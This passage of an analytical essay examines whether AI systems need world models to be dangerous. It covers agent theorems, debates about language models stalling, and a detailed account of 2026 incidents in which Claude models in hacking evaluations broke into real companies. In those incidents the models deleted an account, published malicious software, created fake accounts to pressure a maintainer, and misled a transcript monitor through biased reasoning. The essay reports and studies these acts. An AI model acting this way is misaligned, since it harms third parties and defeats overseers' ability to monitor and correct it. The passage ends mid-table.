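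Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound on the error was uninformative. The method still worked quite well, with an average error of 0.17 for the least experienced agents on the shallowest goals and 0.03 for the most experienced on the deepest. This is good evidence that the method can work on agents that fail completely at some goals. The experiment did not test the more surprising claim that agents built without a world model acquire one, because these agents had an explicit world model from the start, which the researchers hid from the method.

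### Why one step is not enough

At depth one, the bound's denominator is zero, so the bound is uninformative. A second theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that this isn't just a weakness in their proof, at least for agents that care only about the very next state.

Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If pushing a cup from the left works with probability 0.7 and pushing from the right with probability 0.2, the agent should push from the left. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice puts no limit on either number. The proof uses the extreme case where every action has the same effects, so the agent can choose perfectly while knowing nothing about them. The button test avoids this problem by making the agent compare an action's chance of working with its chance of failing. Even with a single try,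 at depth three, the agent's choice shows whether the action's chance of working is above or below a half.

Long goals would not be enough if the agent had only one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a perfect policy for a single reward contains a fixed amount of information about its environment, equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, which is too little to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities. The rest has to come from the agent's choices when it has other goals.

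### New surroundings

A year earlier, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had proved a similar result about agents that keep one goal while their surroundings change. Their example is a doctor who judges how much danger patients are in and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. Suppose the treatment brings down fevers. A normal temperature used to be a good sign, but on this ward it may mean only that the treatment has hidden a symptom. A doctor who had learned only that normal temperatures go with recovery would misjudge these patients, while one who knew what causes what could adjust without experimenting on them.

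Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to make good decisions after a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which records what causes what and how strongly. The model becomes exact as the agent becomes perfect. They concluded that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", meaning a causal model. This is understanding in the practical sense, so the proof is compatible with Searle's view of computers.

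Their conditions are demanding, since the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant feature of the environment. The proof also covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that don't affect the thing being judged, although they expected it to extend further. The 2025 theorem covers agents whose actions change the world, but it guarantees a little less knowledge. If two features of an environment always change together, an agent can do well at every goal there without knowing which one causes the other. It would need to know that if someone changed the environment.

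### Agents that act by chance or can't see everything

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the full state of the world. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, and no real agent sees everything. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

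Randomness makes an agent's choices less informative. An agent that tosses a coin to pick a button wins half the time, whatever the true probability is. That is always at least half the best possible chance of winning, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, yet its choices give no information about the true probability. Cifuentes proved that the method works for any failure rate below 0.5, although the estimates are less precise than those from an agent that never chooses at random.

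Cifuentes also reduced the number of things the agent has to be good at. Ten tries can produce 1,024 different sequences of successes and failures, and the original goals list each sequence under one of the two buttons. For agents that don't act by chance, he needed only goals with two alternatives, such as one success or ten failures in a row.

The extension to partial observation applies even to an agent for which every state looks the same, because the agent can always get back into position by wandering at random for long enough. Only the choice of button requires knowledge. But the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so the agent might achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world.

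A month later, Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) dealt with that problem by having the agent bet on its future observations. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough, because an agent can always bet correctly on whether an event is more likely than not without knowing whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent must instead choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds, its choices reveal the probability. Nayebi also proved that an agent must do badly if its memory treats two pasts as the same when they call for opposite confident bets. Several of the taxi networks had confused different places in much the same way.

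Nayebi's results need the agent to do well only on average, which is a more realistic condition but gives a weaker bound. In the original bound, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, for any failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's bound for fully observed environments, part of the allowed error depends on the average failure rate and does not shrink as the goals get deeper. Nayebi also stresses that an agent has to learn only the distinctions its tasks test. The model also may not cover what would have happened otherwise. For example, an agent may know how often hard and gentle pushes tip over a cup without knowing whether the cup it has just knocked over would have stayed upright after a gentler push.

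### Marcus's objection

Marcus wants a world model to record particular objects and their properties, and he doubts that a function from one state to the next is enough for general AI. But he called the DeepMind work interesting and conceded that "state" is open to interpretation and, read broadly enough, might cover any sort of model.

That concession greatly weakens the objection. If the state of a kitchen includes the position and contents of every cup, a function that predicts the next state has to predict what will happen to the cups.

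Marcus still has a point, because the theorem takes the list of states as given and estimates each transition separately. An enormous table of unrelated numbers would satisfy it. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to store such a table, so an agent that played well in all of them would need something more compact. It might well keep track of pieces and squares, as Othello-GPT keeps track of discs, but the theorem doesn't prove that, or guarantee that a simple probe could find the model inside the network. A programmer could check one entry in the model by giving the agent the right goals, but couldn't correct the entry directly.

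So a critic who adopts Marcus's definition can accept the theorem and still say that language models have no world model. This doesn't support the argument that AI is safe, because an agent that can reliably predict the results of its actions can carry out a long plan, whether or not it contains the kind of record Marcus requires.

### What this does to the need premise

The theorem is the first solid support for part of the need premise. It shows that an agent without a reasonably accurate world model, even an implicit one, must do badly at some long goals. It doesn't specify which goals, but taking control from people trying to prevent it would be a long task full of unfamiliar choices, and a system that couldn't predict the effects of its actions would very probably fail at it. The theorem doesn't support the premise for accidents, which often result from a bad model, or for misuse, where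 a person can do the planning. It also doesn't cover a system that is extremely good at one dangerous thing, because doing well at a single goal requires an agent to learn so little.

The same theorem counts against the conclusion that advanced AI is not a serious danger. An advanced AI system would have to be good at long and varied tasks, so it would have acquired a world model even if nobody designed one. The lack of a world model is therefore reassuring only about systems that are not yet broadly competent. A critic can still argue that such competence will never arrive, or not for a long time. But that is a forecast about capability, and whether limited capability would also limit risk is a separate question.

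A world model can also be used for goals other than those that produced it. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate one contains enough information, in principle, to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal in the same environment. An agent that learned how a company's computers respond to commands while maintaining them would have much of what it needed to plan an attack on them.

An agent can have that information without wanting to use it. In the theorem, all the goals come from outside, and a perfectly obedient agent satisfies the conditions as well as any other. So the theorem doesn't show that capable agents will resist shutdown. It supports only one assumption behind instrumental convergence, that such agents can predict what their actions will lead to. Even that support is limited, because the 2025 theorem requires the agent to be able to get from any state to any other,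 which rules out permanent changes. An agent might have an excellent model of everything reversible and a poor one of its own permanent shutdown, which it can't learn about through repeated trials, although a language model will have read a great deal about computers being switched off.

The theorem also leaves open whether the agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's choices encode one. This matters for understanding how the agent works, but it isn't very reassuring, because the theorem already assumes that the agent reaches its goals, whether or not it uses the model to plan.

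It is hard to tell whether today's AI agents meet the conditions. Under the original theorem, complete failure at a single goal makes δ equal to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the agent's world model. Current agents complete some long jobs but fail at other tasks that look easier, so Nayebi's version, which uses average performance, probably suits them better. But both versions compare an agent with the best possible one, and nobody knows how well that agent would run an office or search the internet.

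Even an agent that met the conditions could be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose an action causes a disaster once in a thousand tries. In the button test with ten tries, a perfect agent makes the same choices as it would if the disaster were impossible. The risk would first change its choice at around 700 tries, in a goal nearly 1,400 items deep. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited competence need to learn only the more common transitions. An agent could therefore do most of its work well without having learned that one of its routine actions occasionally does serious harm.

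## The Claude incidents of 2026: harm by systems that misread their situation

In a 1960 essay in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener treated a machine's lack of understanding as a reason to worry. He argued that anyone who starts a machine that acts too fast for people to stop it had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival. A machine that plays well but doesn't understand the game's purpose could do this without any ill will.

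Wiener's machine is wrong about what people want, and the language models that Marcus worries about are also wrong about where they are and what they are doing. His example is the system prompt, a hidden text that comes before every conversation and is meant to govern the model's behavior. Claude's system prompt prohibited it from giving out information that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, yet the researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick got it to do so. Marcus says this happened because Claude can't connect the words of the rule to a model of human biology or of the conversation it is having, so it is "at a loss to reliably enforce its own instructions".

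If Wiener and Marcus are right, poor understanding makes a capable system more dangerous. A series of accidents in 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, provided unusually good evidence about this, because investigators could replay a run from any point, change the model's input, and check whether the model still did harm.

### Four incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. A fourth turned up in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts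 and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, because one test went wrong in the same way four times.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag) from a target machine. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the real internet because of a misconfiguration. None of the prompts specified which systems were in bounds. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

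Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public code repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it, and Mythos 5 used data it collected from one of them to get into a security company's database.

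The third incident involved an internal research model whose target machine shut down on schedule during the exercise. The model went looking for the target, decided that the internet it had reached was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the company's name and stopped. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

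### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment. Its prompt had told the models that there was no internet, and such exercises often include realistic fake websites, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). On this account, the harm came from a false belief that Anthropic had supplied. That would support Marcus's view, since a system with a wrong picture of its situation can't apply its rules correctly.

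One detail in the July report fits this account badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", so it had connected the rule to its situation, at least briefly. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' security certificates, and the computers' clocks correctly showed that it was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged everything.

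On September 9, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which revised its earlier diagnosis. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. The new assessment identified the faults as *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to finish its task even when this could lead to harm.

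The case for bias rests mainly on comparing how the models judged evidence during their runs with how fresh copies judged it out of context. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly identified something it considered a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed fresh copies each piece of evidence separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system, the copies chose "real" 79% of the time. For the period when the internal research model was actively trying to settle the question, the figures were 31% in the run and 66% out of context.

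This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet. If a model has good reason to think it is in a simulation, one realistic detail is only weak evidence that it isn't. But hundreds of realistic details should make it more doubtful, and Mythos 5 became less doubtful as its run went on. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility about 88% of the time shortly after it had decided to publish the software, about 15% of the time by its 250th action, and close to 0% of the time when it published the software, around its 1,400th action.

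Some of these changes coincided with *compactions*, when the software running the model replaces the long record of its work with a summary so that the run can continue. Acknowledgement of possible harm fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second. This supports Marcus's complaint that language models have no stable record of their situation. But a stable record would have helped only if it had been accurate, and for most of the run Mythos 5 would have recorded that everything was simulated.

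The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 believed its own account. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when they described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. They also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

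Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and other Claude models graded many of the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff. It appears to have published no findings on them by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August, but it is based on that document alone and does not investigate the incidents.

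### Not knowing and not heeding

A system may do harm because it doesn't know that its actions will hurt anyone, or it may know this, or have good reason to suspect it, and carry on anyway. A better understanding of the world would fix only the first problem. To find out which problem had occurred, the researchers edited the transcripts, reran the models from the edited point, and checked whether the models still attacked.

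The researchers began with Mythos 5, replaying it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs, in one case after noting that this looked like the real thing "or a very complete simulation". When the researchers instead added a line stating outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet, it never published the software by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

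Mythos 5 generally acted as if it were certain and disregarded risk. In one replay, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. This was fairly typical. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Believing that there was only a 5% chance of the target being real doesn't excuse going ahead.

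Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read. After three more turns, the reminder stopped it in only 40%, although the model had the same information in both cases.

Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. Asked whether the company it was attacking was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorization. Its usual theory was that the company had come to some arrangement with the organisers. The researchers replayed the moment when it found the company's website, with different additions:

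| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice from the website that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that. Telling it that it lacked permission made a large difference, though it could easily have worked this out itself. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. But it rarely raised the question unprompted, and in replays its reasoning questioned ownership or permission 1.5% of the time.

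The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they inserted one that it was simulated. The researchers don't know whether the model had many chances to stop and eventually took one, or was just lucky that time.

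A separate incident is stronger evidence of not heeding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that nobody was harmed.

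Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for the institute. They found the same bad arguments that the people under attack were simulated, but also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A more accurate world model would not have helped in those cases, because Mythos 5 could already give the right answer. The researchers saw similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

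### How the newer models behaved

Anthropic also built its own simulated exercise, in which the only way to get the flag was to go outside the stated limits. It counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

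The absolute rates are hard to interpret. Another AI system ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described something about the situation as fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it judged that the computers were real but that the people it encountered were bots or actors.

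The two newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a simulation, and when they did conclude this, they did severe harm less often. So the improvement came partly from judging their situation more accurately and partly from more restraint. The researchers also had the newer models take over at the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays, the best result of any model, and Opus 5 never did. Continuing another model's attack may have made them more likely to carry on, but they could see the company's name.

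Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. One possibility is that many of the environments in which Claude trains are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. If so, Mythos 5 learned something that worked almost everywhere in training and failed outside it, like the taxi networks that learned only the shortest routes. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model took reckless or dishonest actions in a mock website or application and treated them as acceptable because nothing was real. In one case it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) anyway.

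Another finding suggests that the model's goals were distorting its beliefs. Some of Anthropic's training environments set a task that is impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only for accepting this and not trying to get round it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without. It released the second because employees found it much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. A version later trained with a larger set of these environments scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

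These environments teach a model when to give up and don't seem designed to teach it how to recognise a real website, yet models trained on more of them reasoned more fairly about whether their surroundings were real. Another experiment is consistent with this result. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Once it was free to stop, it had much less incentive to reach the convenient conclusion that it was in a replica of the internet.

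This complicates the need premise, which treats a world model as something a system either has or lacks. Mythos 5 modeled computers well enough to pursue a complicated plan over more than a thousand actions, but it was wrong about the one fact that would have required it to give up.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI threatens humanity, thinks 2026's rogue-agent incidents in general show poor engineering. He told *Fortune* on October 1, "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents were "totally preventable". The article names one incident, which was OpenAI's.

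He has a good case about the sandboxes. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar accident with OpenAI's models. Irregular found that they had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in their exercise.

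But a leak doesn't explain the British incident, since the institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In the Hugging Face case, better engineering might still have contained OpenAI's models, but they got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Sandboxes are also of limited use for agents whose ordinary work is on the internet. An agent that books travel or maintains a company's website needs access to real systems, so its safety depends partly on how it behaves when it reaches the wrong one.

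LeCun's other claim, that the agents did exactly what people asked, is true of Anthropic's incidents only if it refers to the literal wording of the prompts, which asked for a flag and didn't rule anything out. Nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to delete a stranger's account to get one, and Opus 4.7 could produce that answer when questioned. Wiener warned about machines that follow their instructions but do something nobody wanted, so LeCun's description is an odd reason to have "zero concerns", as he told *Fortune* he did.

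### How serious were the incidents?

The damage was fairly small. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software belonged to security companies that install new software to check it for threats. In every incident a single copy of Claude was working on the task it had been given, and the researchers found no coordination between copies, no other goals and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking used in its released models, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything.

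The incidents are therefore strong evidence against the need premise for accidents, but much weaker evidence against it for loss of control, because no one was trying to stop these models and they didn't resist anyone. A system that mistakes a real company for a fake one would also be at some disadvantage in a struggle with people who knew the company was real.

Still, the models' mistakes made them harder to supervise. Anthropic has a Claude-based monitor that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. When the researchers gave it the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning had convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The false belief had spread from Mythos 5 to the monitor without either system needing to deceive anyone. People were also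 slow to notice the problem, and Anthropic didn't find the earliest incident, which happened in January, until August.

More accurate models would make fewer mistakes like Mythos 5's. They would also be better at recognising tests, and Anthropic warns that they may behave better only when they recognise one. Anthropic's simulated exercise already has a version of this problem, since a model that correctly identifies the exercise as fake and then attacks has not shown what it would do to a real company. As models get better at recognising such exercises, the exercises will reveal less about the models' behaviour elsewhere.

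## If language models stall: what follows for the systems that replace them?

The systems that broke into other people's computers in 2026 were language models working as agents. Many critics think that language models will never become advanced AI, however much data and computing power companies put into them. That would be good news about the risk only if the persistence premise holds, meaning that whatever replaces language models also lacks world models and understanding.

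### Just a chatbot

The economics blogger Noah Smith made the reassuring case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that people who worry about AI had spent years thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do everything a person can, whereas language models only talk, and only when asked. He compared them to the gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, which everyone assumes is attached to an arm.

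He then listed six ways humanity could die out, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots. He thought a chatbot would add very little to the risk of each, because nobody sensible would let one decide whether to launch missiles, and terrorists could already find information with search engines.

This is a pretty good argument about the chatbots of early 2023. But Smith also wrote that AGI "might indeed kill us all", so his conclusion doesn't cover the systems people were mostly worried about. Those people could take comfort from it only if AGI was a long way off, and his main support for that was the possibility that language models hadn't brought it any closer.

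Smith also changed his view of language models themselves. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he says he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had missed that computer code is a language too, and an easier one to learn, because a machine can check whether code works. A model that writes and runs code can do things without persuading anyone to do them. Smith now worries most about a terrorist who gets an AI to design viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them, a danger that would remain even if language models never became AGI.

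### The Munk debate

On June 22, 2023, four scientists met in Toronto to debate whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

In interviews with The Hub (2023), Bengio and LeCun agreed that the language models at the time were missing something. Bengio said they had a kind of intuition but couldn't deliberate, and he didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. LeCun said they couldn't plan, and bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control. With eighteen months left, the leading systems are still built on language models.

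Bengio and LeCun disagreed about what would follow if language models stalled. Bengio pointed out that many researchers were looking for the missing ingredients and might take a few years or a few decades to find them. He didn't think humanity should gamble on which. LeCun compared making advanced AI safe in 2023 to making turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to start with weaker versions that they could switch off, and to stop if they couldn't make the technology safe.

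Mitchell came closer to relying on the persistence premise. She said that people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and much of this knowledge is never written down, so a system that learns passively from language can't have it. She saw no evidence that AI would replace people in the near future. Her point about infants gives us reason to doubt that text is enough, but no reason to think that engineers can't build a machine that learns by acting, which is roughly what LeCun wanted to do.

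Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% after it, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) counts as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Nobody knows how many people replied, so the three-point drop is poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

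### Byrnes and the chess engine

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models will fall short, but he is still very worried about AI risk. He wrote *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) because he was annoyed that people kept treating a limit on language models as proof that AI is safe. One of his examples is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which argues that a model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that if robot bodies turn out to be necessary, people will build AIs with robot bodies, and that we should ask whether those AIs will be dangerous.

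His other example is Sarah Constantin, whose essay "Why I am not an AI doomer" accepted that AGI would kill everyone by default and that making it safe was hard. She doubted only that it would come soon, or from bigger language models. She later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she had "seriously underrated the AI industry", although she still saw no real agency in current models.

Byrnes thinks a stall would be evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. In 2023 he felt fairly sure that AI wouldn't transform the world that year or the next, but much less sure about anything later. Ten or twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent a new technique, refine it and scale it up. But he sees no reason why a stall would make advanced AI more likely to go well. He would worry slightly less if language models were enough to reach advanced AI, since he expects the alternative to be planning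 systems that are harder to align.

In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". He noted that chess engines keep getting better, with Stockfish 18 easily beating Stockfish 17, but that no chess engine is going to take over the world. Language models might also improve indefinitely at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.

This version of the critics' view is hard to refute, because it allows for any amount of progress on the first set of things. It is also hard to test, because other people can't check whether language models are acquiring what Byrnes thinks they lack. He won't say in public what that is, since a correct answer might help someone build dangerous AI sooner.

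### Famous proofs and coffee mugs

Anyone can check which tasks language models fail, and by late 2026 these were an odd collection. That November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis's generalised form and verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The paper's own questions are easier, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

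The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. A family was included only if at least three out of four people solved its original question and at least one leading model got it wrong at least once. The five best of the 18 models tested answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, while people scored 90.8% on the original questions. The average for those five models fell to 85.8% when the researchers counted how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

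If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The exam can't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed. It also has no human score for 16 answers in a row.

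Models show the same weakness on other tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53% of them to perception, 41% to missing something that the picture only implied, and 5% to abstract reasoning. For 62% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models answered correctly in any of three attempts, though this was before GPT-6 Astra was added. *FlowBench* (2026) is an exception. GPT-6 Astra, which has no special module for three-dimensional space, correctly answered 94.2% of its questions about the relative positions of objects, compared with 87.2% for people. The comparison is rough because the people and the model answered different sets of questions.

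None of this looks much like a stall. It fits Byrnes's picture of a system that is superb at some things and poor at others, and it gives some reason to expect clumsy robots. But mathematics, programming and breaking into computers require very little vision. A critic who expects poor vision to keep AI safe would have to explain why a dangerous system would need visual skills such as counting objects.

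### One limit or two?

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, thinks that language models really are limited and really are safe, for the same reason. The argument in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes roughly like this:

1. The systems people have long feared can model the world, privately work out which actions would best achieve their goals, and deceive anyone in the way. Humans are the only known example.
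2. Language models don't do this, so they won't wipe out humanity however large they get.
3. The same inability stops them from doing the most valuable things people do, such as inventing whole new fields of science.
4. So anyone who removes the limit on what AI can achieve will also remove the limit on how dangerous it is.

The leading companies are trying to do that. Ruthenis imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that current systems are safe and keeps improving them with that conclusion in mind. She later finds a small change that gets around an annoying limitation, but doesn't notice that her argument for safety depended on that limitation.

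The theorem about general agents supports part of this, since an agent can't become good at a wide enough range of long tasks without learning to predict what its actions will do. The recent proofs seem to count against the claim about what language models can achieve, because Ruthenis expected them to remain "just another technology" and make no stellar discoveries of their own. A defender could answer that the systems behind those proofs also learned by trial and error, so they aren't plain language models. Ruthenis allowed that more elaborate systems built around a language model might escape both limits. But if the defender is right, companies have already moved on from the safe kind of system.

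Readers who commented on the post questioned whether there is only one limit. One distinguished what an agent can work out in writing from what its network can work out in a single *forward pass*, the computation that produces one token. An agent might be able to automate research while doing all its serious planning in text that people can read, which would make hidden scheming very difficult. The commenter thought there was about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while still being this weak within a single forward pass. Ruthenis replied that a system couldn't do all of research without reasoning about consequences. The commenter agreed, but said the agent would do that reasoning in readable text.

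This is a good objection because it describes a system that avoids the limit on capability but keeps part of the limit on risk. The Claude incidents make it less reassuring, though, because Anthropic's monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning and judged from it that nothing real was under attack.

Another commenter objected that people had "dreamed up" the systems Ruthenis fears, and asked for evidence that future designs would resemble them. Ruthenis cited humans as evidence. The commenter replied that humans also tend to care about each other and not destroy the world, and that an analogy is useful only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. A third reader imagined scientists catching an animal as clever as a chimpanzee from a planet of hostile aliens and teaching it to summarise novels and follow instructions, and suggested that this should somewhat reassure us. Ruthenis compared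 this to a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a powerful neighbouring civilisation and concludes that the neighbours don't want the tribe's land.

The demand for evidence weakens Ruthenis's case considerably, because nobody has studied the next design and so nobody can be confident that it will scheme. But for the same reason, nobody can be confident that it will be safe, and anyone who infers safety from a stall in language models needs that confidence.

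### Alexander's arithmetic

Even if AI needs a fundamentally new idea, that idea might come soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The *transformer*, the network design behind modern language models, is nine years old. So Alexander expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

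The calculation assumes that we are looking at the current paradigm at a random moment in its life. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter. If so, the nine years so far are at least three quarters of the total, so the total is at most 12 years and no more than three are left. For something that has already lasted a years, the general formula is

P(it ends within t more years) = t / (a + t)

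With a = 9, this gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander also considers the case where AI needs something as new as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. That makes a = 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. People who think language models will be enough give dates that are about as early. Someone who expects a new paradigm therefore can't treat advanced AI as a problem for the distant future.

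The result depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. This table applies the formula to five of the advances on Alexander's own list:

| The missing idea is as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
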